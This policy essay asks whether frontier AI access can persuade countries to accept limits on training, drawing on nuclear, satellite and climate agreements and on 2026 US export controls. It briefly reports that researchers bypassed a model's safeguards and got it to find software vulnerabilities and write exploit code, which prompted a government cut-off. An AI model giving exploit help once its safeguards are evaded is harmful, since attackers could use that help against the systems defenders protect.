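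The example also assumes that governments care only about averages. A government that runs its power grid or cyber defences on a foreign model may worry much more about a bad year than an average one, and would need more than 75% certainty. The temporary American cut-off of June 2026 showed that the risk is real.

### How good the alternative is

For most countries, the realistic alternative to frontier access is an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far these models lagged behind the frontier between 1 January and 28 May 2026, using a score that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

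The estimate depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the test results. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score raised the average lag to six months. The actual lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the comparison omits the best models that leading companies haven't released.

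In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on computer networks, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the longer simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and warns that none of these results can be extended to other abilities.

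Open-weight models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A country could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. More attempts might not make up for a weaker model, though, since AISI found that V4-Pro didn't get as far as a closed model released seven months earlier.

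Newer measurements of the gap vary. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) placed GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind on cyber skills. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the general gap could grow to as much as nine months. This projection depends partly on whether American companies can stop distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's outputs. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation.

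A general lag of three to six months therefore seems a reasonable estimate for late 2026, with a longer lag for cyber skills. If the general lag stays that short, a coalition that offers only use of its best model is giving members a head start of a few months in exchange for a training limit that may last for decades.

The alternative could get worse, however. Almost all of the largest and best open-weight models come from China, according to a September 2026 analysis by the research firm RedMonk, summarised in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Their developers have begun to attach conditions. Moonshot AI tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max. Developers in general are also waiting longer to publish the weights after announcing a model. In July the White House suggested it might ban American companies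 from using Chinese models. A US-led coalition could ask the same of its members.

A coalition could also weaken the outside option through its control of chips. Open-weight models are free to download, but countries still have to pay for hardware to run them, and Forethought's plan would let only members buy the best hardware. If China joined a coalition and stopped releasing new models, every other country's outside option would get worse at once. A government therefore has to estimate how good the alternatives will be after other countries have joined. Governments could rush to join once the coalition looks likely to succeed, or all keep waiting if it doesn't.

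People could keep using weights they had already downloaded for as long as they had working chips, so the outside option would not disappear, though it would stop improving.

### What a few months are worth

The same lag can mean a small or a very large difference in capability, depending on how fast the frontier advances. If some measure of capability doubles every eight months, a model four months behind has about 71% of the leader's capability. If the measure doubles every four months, the model has 50%, and if it doubles every two months, the model has 25%. These rates are illustrative, but they show why governments should not judge an offer by the number of months alone.

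Recent measurements may already show this effect. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. That gap looks wide for a model that Raschka put only 93 days behind the frontier. Both measurements could be right if the frontier had just jumped, because a lag measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's level, while a score gap measures how far it has moved since. Part of the score gap may also come from tests recently added to the index, on which Chinese models did worse.

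For many uses, a country doesn't need the best model. RedMonk thinks open-weight models became good enough for practical work between April and July 2026, judging them against leading closed models released in November 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) similarly found that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that had made closed models commercially successful. A tax office that uses such a model to sort letters, for example, loses very little when a better one appears elsewhere.

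Cyber defence is different because its value depends on what attackers have. AISI describes the lag as a short period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. A country outside the coalition would not get this head start, because it would receive the open-weight model no earlier than criminals do.

Recent large jumps in capability make this more serious. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, produced some of the largest advances in cyber capability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI said it could not use the lag it had measured to predict when open-weight models would match them.

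Rapid progress therefore makes frontier access more valuable and losing it more damaging. In the illustrative example, suppose faster progress reduces the relative value of open-weight models from 80 to 60 and leaves a member that loses access with 30. The minimum certainty of continued access needed to justify joining falls from 75% to 57%. If losing access left the member with nothing, the minimum would be 70%. Governments would have more reason to join in either case, but the increase would be much smaller if they had no fallback.

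### Why outsiders may prefer to wait

Outsiders can benefit from more than open-weight models. If members test their models carefully and stop racing, they reduce the danger to everyone, including countries that have promised nothing. Economists call this free-riding and have studied it most closely in environmental treaties.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in a treaty that no higher authority could enforce. Such a treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Barrett found that a stable treaty could have many members only when cooperation achieved little more than the countries would have achieved separately.

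A simplified example, not taken from his paper, shows why. Ten identical countries each choose how much restraint to exercise. Each unit of restraint gives every country a benefit of 1. The country exercising it loses half the square of its own total units, so each additional unit brings a larger loss than the last. A country acting alone chooses one unit. Coalition members count the benefits to one another, so each member of a four-country coalition chooses four units.

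| Members | Benefit to each member, after costs | Benefit to each outsider, after costs | What a member would get if it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | – |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 81.5 |

Each of the ten countries would get 50 in a full coalition, compared with 9.5 if there were no coalition. But any one of them could get 81.5 by leaving, because it would avoid most of the burden while the other nine still contributed nine units each. The coalition shrinks until it has three members, at which point no member would gain by leaving.

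A reward that only members receive can change this result. It has to be worth at least 1.5 to each member to keep a fourth member, and at least 31.5 to keep all ten. Frontier access could be such a reward if outsiders can't get something nearly as good for free.

### Nordhaus's climate club

A coalition can also penalise countries for staying outside. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into making the goods. The tariff was meant to make membership attractive rather than to correct the price of particular goods.

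Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 world regions, using carbon prices of $12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no effective club was stable. At the two lower prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. A $50 price required a higher tariff, and at $100 even a 10% tariff did not sustain a large club. A modest penalty could therefore support moderate obligations, but not very demanding ones.

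The tariff works partly because members collect revenue and may buy imports more cheaply, which gives them a reason to carry out the threat. The penalty also becomes more severe as the club grows, because outsiders can sell to fewer countries without paying it. Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but preventing retaliation would probably require changes to trade law.

In the participation formula, a penalty T lowers the value of staying out from O to O − T. In the earlier example, a penalty of 10 reduces the minimum certainty of access from 75% to 50%. The coalition could then attract members while offering much less reliable access. This would suit the supplier but not the recipients, who would be joining partly to escape a penalty the coalition had created. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar form of coercion, in which leading states restrict trade in technology that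 would otherwise have spread, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for an agreement that mainly benefits themselves.

An AI coalition can offer a reward that a climate treaty lacks, because a company can refuse a country an account but nobody can exclude it from a more stable climate. However, refusing to sell access usually loses money, whereas a tariff brings in revenue. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report that data centres in Asia had spare computing capacity after the United States tightened its rules on renting it to Chinese customers. Members that bear such losses will be tempted to make exceptions.

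Which countries join also matters more for AI than for the climate. Emissions cuts add up, so a club that covers half the world's emissions can still do a lot of good. Frontier AI is concentrated in very few countries, and one capable non-member could undo much of what the others achieved. A coalition of three countries could control most frontier development if they were the right three, which makes Barrett's result less discouraging for AI. But the countries that matter most also have the best alternatives to joining, and they would be the hardest to penalise.

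Finally, a tariff on an outsider's exports gives it little reason to emit more, but excluding China from AI could start the race that the coalition is meant to prevent, as Forethought concedes. Excluding a country that has no chips or engineers carries less risk.

### Who has a programme to give up

How much members give up by renouncing development depends on where the coalition sets the limit, which Forethought puts at 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open-weight models of early 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A member could use about 170 times as much without asking permission. Epoch AI's more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half the limit. Most members could therefore still train models like those they could build now, but would give up the right to train larger ones, which they might want to do in the future.

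The draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence sets a limit a thousand times lower than Forethought's. A country with one good laboratory could probably accept Forethought's limit without losing much at first, but the lower limit would end the laboratory's main line of work.

China would lose the most of any country likely to receive an offer. Its developers are close to the frontier, and its open-weight models give it influence over countries that use them. If it accepted a strict limit, it would lose that influence as well as its AGI programme. The United States would give up even more under a universal halt, but in a US-led project it would keep its own programme and ask others to stop theirs.

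A few other countries have something substantial to lose. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues named France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as places where companies were pursuing frontier capabilities, although only the United States and China then clearly hosted the most advanced developers. How much these countries would lose depends on whether they would ever have funded a frontier programme. If Leicht's estimate of $500 billion for a serious attempt is roughly right, some of them would be giving up a plan they could not have afforded alone.

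Most countries have no frontier AI programme. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that no low- or middle-income country could fund a frontier training run alone. The claim is too broad if it includes China, but plausible for nearly all the others. These countries would therefore give up almost nothing by promising not to train frontier models.

They might still gain little by joining. Stauffacher thinks that adapting open-weight models to local languages, farming, health and law would provide most of the benefits for development at a fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. If so, O is close to A in the formula. Many of these countries also need electricity, internet connections and trained staff before they can make much use of any model, so a coalition might attract them more easily by offering a power station than a better API.

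Their promises also do little to help the coalition prevent rival training. If countries with small AI programmes get better terms than countries with none, a government could have a reason to start a programme just to bargain it away. The coalition could avoid this by rewarding countries for policing misuse and refusing to host unregulated data centres, which are useful whether or not the country could train a model.

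Stauffacher gives another reason to include them. He argues that most countries will reject binding rules on extreme risks if the states that already have the technology appear to be stopping others from developing it. He would therefore apply the binding rules only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show exceptional capabilities, and pair them with funded access. Part of that funding would go to open models that any country could use. Funding open models would make the bargain fairer, but it would also give every country the coalition hoped to recruit a better alternative to joining.

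## What nuclear and satellite agreements show about access in exchange for restraint

Governments have exchanged access for restraint before, and two of those bargains lasted long enough to judge. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most countries renounced nuclear weapons and kept a right to civilian nuclear technology. Under the Intelsat agreements, countries shared one satellite network and had to consult the other members before using separate systems. The nuclear restraint has held for more than fifty years, with a few serious exceptions. The satellite restraint began to weaken within about a decade, although the network worked well.

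### Two permanent classes of state

The NPT opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That means the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and because the treaty fixes the date, nothing a country does later can move it up. The main terms are these:

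- Article II: non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons.
- Article IV: all members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to do so should share equipment, materials and knowledge.
- Article VI: all members, including the five weapon states, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
- Article X: a member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

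Article II of the NPT bans non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA inspections. Article VI commits all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament but sets no deadline or target. American and Russian arsenals did shrink under separate bilateral treaties, but the other NPT members had no power to keep those treaties in force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) reports that Russia halted inspections under New START, the last of these treaties, in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February. New START expired in February 2026.

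The non-weapon states once had some leverage over disarmament, because the NPT's members had to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the weapon states no longer had to worry that it might lapse. Most countries without the bomb apparently valued their neighbours' restraint more than the chance to bargain for faster disarmament. A country joining an AGI coalition on provisional terms could face the same choice at the first review.

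A country can gain influence in the IAEA by building a strong civilian nuclear industry, even though it can never become a recognised weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Wasil and colleagues report that 13 of the 35 seats on the agency's board go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and that members elect the other 22 with regional balance in mind.

### Whether civilian help bought restraint

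Two statistical studies found that countries that received more civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, the opposite of what should happen if access buys restraint.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start and to finish a weapons programme, especially if they faced a military threat. He argues that a civilian programme trains engineers and supplies equipment, which makes a bomb cheaper and gives leaders more confidence that they could build it. A later security crisis can then lead them to start a weapons programme.

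In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received technical assistance from the IAEA with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of processes that makes reactor fuel and handles it after use. This result is awkward for the treaty because the IAEA also inspects for weapons programmes.

Neither study proves that the assistance caused the weapons programmes. A government that secretly wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for civilian help, which would produce the same pattern. Signed agreements are also a rough measure of help, since some lead to a power station and others to little more than an exchange of scientists. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, emphasises sensitive transfers, such as enrichment and reprocessing technology, over civilian cooperation in general. Nicholas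 Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, partly because they attract scrutiny and leave a country with more to lose from sanctions.

These findings are consistent if the kind of help matters more than the amount. An enrichment plant brings a country closer to a bomb in a way that medical isotopes do not. In AI, API access is more like the isotopes and large quantities of chips are more like the enrichment plant, so a coalition that rewarded restraint with chips would give its members the means to abandon that restraint.

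The studies compare countries that received more help with those that received less. The treaty may have restrained both groups, so the studies don't show that it failed as a whole. But they do weaken the claim that civilian technology was the reason for the restraint. Security probably mattered more. Many countries that could have built a bomb depended on American protection, and the United States was willing to use that dependence. In the mid-1970s, for example, it pressed South Korea to give up a plan to buy a reprocessing plant from France. An AGI coalition led by the United States would have the same kind of leverage over American allies, but much less over other countries.

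### Leaving the treaty and staying outside it

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. It separated plutonium while a member, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze that work in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and it tested its first weapon in October 2006. The UN Security Council imposed no sanctions for the withdrawal. It first imposed them in 2006, after missile and nuclear tests.

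Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave without returning what it gained as a member. North Korea kept its reactor, trained staff and plutonium when it left. A country leaving an AGI coalition would similarly keep its chips, its engineers and any model weights stored on its territory. The coalition would therefore need to decide what a departing member must return, and how to enforce that, before it shares anything.

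India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agreed on common limits to nuclear exports. In 1992 the group adopted a general condition of supply that buyers open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India could not meet that condition without opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

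In September 2008, after American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. India kept its weapons, opened only the facilities it listed as civilian to inspection, and repeated a voluntary promise not to test. It therefore got much of the access that other countries had received for renouncing the bomb. The exclusion had hurt India for more than thirty years, but it ended because India had become too important a partner and market for the United States to keep out.

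The exemption did not cause large numbers of countries to leave the treaty, and North Korea remains the only one to have announced its withdrawal. Still, a large country considering an AGI coalition could reasonably conclude that it might do better by building its own models and negotiating later. Smaller countries couldn't count on the same treatment, because suppliers would have less to gain from exempting them.

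Iran's case shows how restraint can fail after a breach. Wasil and colleagues describe a secret nuclear programme that an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002. The IAEA then inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the Security Council, since it cannot punish a country itself. Sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to tighter limits and inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran complied at first, then broke the limits step by step as the sanctions tightened. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

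Iran complied in exchange for sanctions relief, a condition that was no longer met once Washington withdrew it. Inspectors could verify that Iran was keeping to the limits, but they could not make Washington keep providing the relief.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in exchange for a legal route to civilian nuclear technology. The five recognised weapon states kept their arsenals and made very few enforceable concessions. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Of the four outside the recognised five, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal. That is a good record for a treaty that treats its members so unequally, but it is probably due more to alliances, fear of neighbours and the threat of sanctions than to the offer of civilian technology.

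### A satellite network with a dominant founder

Intelsat offered its members more and asked less of them. It grew from 14 members in 1964 to 68 by 1969, according to *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit* (Schwartz, 1986). European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology and settled for the best terms they could get, according to Forethought. The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the first negotiations because it expected them to demand one vote per country. It also insisted on including Japan, Canada and Australia to balance the Europeans.

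*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966) sets out the founding terms. Each member had a fixed quota that determined both its share of the satellites' cost and its number of votes. COMSAT, a private company that the US Congress had created, both represented the United States and managed the system.

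The United States held about 60%, and ordinary decisions needed only a simple majority, so it could make them alone. For fourteen kinds of major decision, it needed 12.5 more points from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches for the first global network, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if members had not agreed within sixty days. According to Forethought, Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the European members could delay the United States but not stop it. Later members could hold no more than 17% in total, which limited how far they could dilute American control.

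Members received satellite service, a return on their investment and a chance to win contracts. They could also use inventions from jointly financed work without paying royalties, but only for the shared network. The agreement excluded inventions related to rockets and launching. The United States was the only member that could launch these satellites, and it kept that technology to itself because the same rockets could carry nuclear warheads.

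In return for these favourable terms, Washington had to promise that members would negotiate a permanent agreement later. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink by then, and it did. The permanent terms took effect in February 1973 and appear in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981). Votes on the board were now weighted by each member's use of the network, and no board member could cast more than 40% of the total. COMSAT's management contract was to end within six years.

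A major decision could pass with the approval of at least four board members holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three board members, whatever their share of the votes. With 40%, the United States could block the first route alone but needed three allies to block the second. It had lost both its guaranteed veto and the power to decide ordinary matters alone. Forethought's plan for AGI, with its 52% American stake, is closer to the 1964 terms than to the 1973 terms.

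Membership also widened beyond American allies. According to the United Nations record, Taiwan, then a member as the Republic of China, gave notice in September 1976 and left that December. China joined the following August. The record includes no reason for either decision, but the sequence is a partial precedent for Forethought's hope that keeping Taiwan out of the founding group would make it easier for China to join an AGI project.

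### What members owed before launching their own satellites

The United States wanted one global satellite system, while the Europeans wanted the right to build others if their national interests required it. According to Schwartz, negotiators avoided a breakdown in 1964 by putting the goal of a single system in the preamble, limiting the arrangement to about five years, and relying on spoken understandings that members would not set up rival systems. No article of the interim agreement prohibited a separate system.

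When talks on Intelsat's permanent agreement began in 1969, the United States proposed an explicit ban on separate systems for international public services such as telephone calls. France led the opposition, which worried about losing control over communications and thought too many Intelsat contracts were going to American companies. The United States had weakened its case by proposing separate satellites for domestic use.

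Satellite coverage had also become cheaper. Early plans had assumed 20 to 50 satellites in low orbits, which no country could easily pay for and coordinate alone. By 1965 it was clear that three satellites in much higher orbits could cover the globe, which made both the shared network and any rival to it cheaper to build. Better algorithms could likewise make it cheaper to train a model outside an AGI coalition.

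The compromise became Article XIV, under which a member's duties depended on what it wanted a separate satellite to do.

| Purpose of the separate system | What the member had to do | What Intelsat considered |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public services | Consult the board | Technical compatibility |
| International public services | Share all relevant information and consult the assembly of member states | Technical compatibility, significant economic harm to Intelsat, and effects on direct links between its members |
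| Specialised services, such as weather and navigation | Share all relevant information with the assembly | Technical compatibility |
| National security only | Nothing | Nothing |

Intelsat had six months to respond, and its findings were only recommendations. The assembly could expel a member for breaking an obligation, but a member that consulted properly and then ignored the advice had arguably met its obligation. In 1984, Intelsat's director general, Richard Colino, suggested a stricter reading. Another part of the article required members to act consistently with the preamble, whose aim was still a single global system, so he thought members might have to avoid acts that would defeat that aim.

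Intelsat also had little to withhold. All users paid the same rate for a given type of service, and the agreement allowed organisations in non-member countries to use the network. An expelled member would have lost its votes and its claim on future profits but could probably have kept buying the service. Fair access was one of Intelsat's main achievements, but it meant the organisation could impose almost no penalty on a member that built a competitor.

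### How the duty weakened

Schwartz counts six separate international systems that went through the consultation process by the mid-1980s. Intelsat found that none would cause it significant harm. Intelsat approved the first, an American maritime system, in 1974. Later ones included a European network backed by 22 countries, an Arab League system and a network for Indonesia and its neighbours. In 1980 Intelsat cleared Algeria, a member, to use the Soviet Union's rival system for telephone and television service.

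Each approval may have been reasonable alone, because a regional system with modest traffic took little business from a global one. But every approval made the next applicant harder to refuse, and the rule set no limit on the total. A coalition that judged requests to exceed a training limit one at a time could face the same problem, especially if each member expected to need an exemption later.

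The decisive change came from the United States. Five companies applied to run private satellite services between America and either Europe or Latin America. On 28 November 1984 President Reagan determined that separate systems were in the national interest, and in July 1985 the Federal Communications Commission conditionally authorised them. The companies could sell capacity for private company networks and television but could not connect to the public telephone network. The 1962 act that created COMSAT had already reserved the United States' right to set up additional systems.

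Intelsat's uniform prices helped poorer countries with little traffic, but large American customers had come to want services designed for them. As a result, the United States, which had argued hardest for a single network, had the strongest commercial reason to leave it.

In the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone traffic. Members could lay cables without consulting anyone because Article XIV applied only to satellites. Competitors' lower prices forced Intelsat to cut its own. By then the end of the Cold War had also removed most of the political reason for American support. Members privatised the organisation in 2001. According to Forethought, Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international communication satellites for more than a decade. The restraint therefore lasted roughly as long as few members could afford an alternative.

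After the sale, governments kept a supervisory body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to make sure that the private company continued to meet the network's core principles, as the amended *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* provides. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) describes an amendment that protects members' interests in radio frequencies tied to certain orbital positions if the company gives up the frequencies, uses them in ways the agreement doesn't allow or goes bankrupt. ITSO might also have to act if the company wants to sell them. Members no longer owned the network, but they kept a claim on scarce frequencies that the company still needed. Countries in an AGI project might find it easier to keep rights over land, power or chips than over a model that will soon be out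 of date.

### Why AI is a harder case

A reactor needs fuel, parts and maintenance for decades, so its supplier can respond to a breach by stopping deliveries. A member that has a copy of a model's weights needs nothing more from the developer. This makes the highest tier of an AGI coalition riskier to grant than almost anything civilian nuclear suppliers sold. Chips are more like nuclear equipment, and their supply may be easier to control. Belfield reports that each type of item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, compared with one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. Unlike Intelsat's launchers, chips depend on several countries, and those countries could restrain Washington as well as help it restrain others.

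Diplomacy would also have to be much faster for AGI than it was for satellites. Intelsat's members took four years to negotiate and ratify their permanent agreement, which was workable because satellites took years to build. Leading open-weight models are now only about three to six months behind the frontier in general ability. Under a rule like Article XIV, a coalition could spend six months deciding whether a proposed model was acceptable. By then, anyone might be able to download a model about as good as the best ones available when the review began.

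The speed of technical change also affects what a treaty can prohibit. The NPT could classify countries permanently by whether they had set off a nuclear explosion, because an explosion is unmistakable. A limit on training compute becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, so members would have to keep renegotiating the central term of the bargain. Renegotiation can give smaller members more power, as it did at Intelsat, but it also gives every member regular opportunities to weaken the limit.

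The other large difference is who owns the technology. Governments built nuclear weapons themselves, so they could promise to limit them. They also paid for much of the early satellite research, and the US government controlled the rockets. AT&T, the telephone company, had planned its own satellite network, but Congress created COMSAT before AT&T had a commercial service to defend. In AI, private companies already lead development, own most of the chips and have customers around the world. Applications from just five companies helped to change American satellite policy in 1984, and a coalition would have to restrain AI companies that have far more money and more to lose than those five did.

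## Whether the leading state can be held to its promises

The United States supported Intelsat's single network while it needed partners, and authorised competitors once large American customers wanted something different. Members of an AGI coalition would be in a weaker position than Intelsat's members were, because they would have to close or forgo their own frontier programmes, contribute money and chips, and then wait for a model that ran largely on American machines. Once the model existed, they would depend more on the United States, which would need them less. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a government can make a promise sincerely and later find it not worth keeping.

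Suppose the leading state would gain 100 by shutting out its partners, whose chips, money and markets are worth 30 a year to it. If it would need four years to replace them, it would lose 120 by breaking its promise, so it does better to keep it. If AGI lets it replace them in two years, it would lose only 60 and would do better to break the promise. The position of Intelsat's smaller members improved over time because satellite technology spread. In an AI coalition, the leader's position would improve instead if its models sped up its own research.

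### Three groups of countries

The US government has already sorted countries into tiers of access. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set how many advanced AI chips each country could buy. The top group, the United States and 18 allies, could buy them with few limits. It included Taiwan and all nine founders in Forethought's plan. About 120 countries in the middle group could each buy up to roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, or more if they accepted security conditions. China, Russia and about twenty others could get almost none. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

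The United States set the groups alone and left some friendly countries out of the top one. Poland and Portugal, though NATO members, were in the middle group with India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

The tiers never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026 (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). Countries in the middle group escaped their ceiling only because the US government, which had set it, decided not to enforce it.

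### The cut-off of June 2026

Access to models changed much faster. By early June 2026 Anthropic had let organisations in more than 15 countries check their own systems with Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. They included healthcare, communications, power and water providers, according to *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. On 9 June the company released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public.

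At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

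As Anthropic described it, the directive made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users lost access to the model along with everyone else.

The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is correct, the directive deprived foreign defenders of a useful tool while withholding very little from attackers.

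At the G7 summit in Evian-les-Bains, France, leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, three diplomatic sources told Reuters. One said the partners could be countries or companies. Another said several delegations had raised wider access with US representatives, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, around the opening dinner on 15 June. Wider access would have let G7 members use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.

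Americans got their access back first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government on when its foreign partners could have Mythos 5. Its 1 July announcement that access to both models was back did not mention those partners.

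Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In a letter to the company, he tied the decision to its agreement to detect and fix security risks. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also promised American officials earlier access to important new models, their safeguards and some of its computing power. Anthropic did not mention the G7 talks in its account of the negotiations, so it is hard to credit the allies with the result.

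The government's intervention affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the government barred the release, which suggests there may be little difference between a request and an order.

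### The access rules now

The controls on these two models have ended, but no public rule guarantees any country access to the next ones. On 2 June, ten days before the cut-off, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI under which the National Security Agency runs classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may choose those partners together with officials.

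The order is explicitly voluntary and disclaims any power to license models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that developers might come to treat it as compulsory anyway. The June directive soon showed that the administration could recall a model by other means.

In October the administration had still not published its framework for new models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and considers it an open question whether developers may share models with foreign governments at all. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) notes that no single federal law covers the use or development of AI. An ally deciding whether to give up its own programme therefore cannot look up its tier, the conditions for keeping it or the procedure for appealing.

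The rules for chips are public but have changed just as abruptly. The November rule on remote access departs from earlier official advice that export controls did not cover the sale of computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Foreign data centres that already supplied significant capacity to Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain licences, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). They had bought their chips under different terms. The same rule loosened American policy in one respect, by removing the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights.

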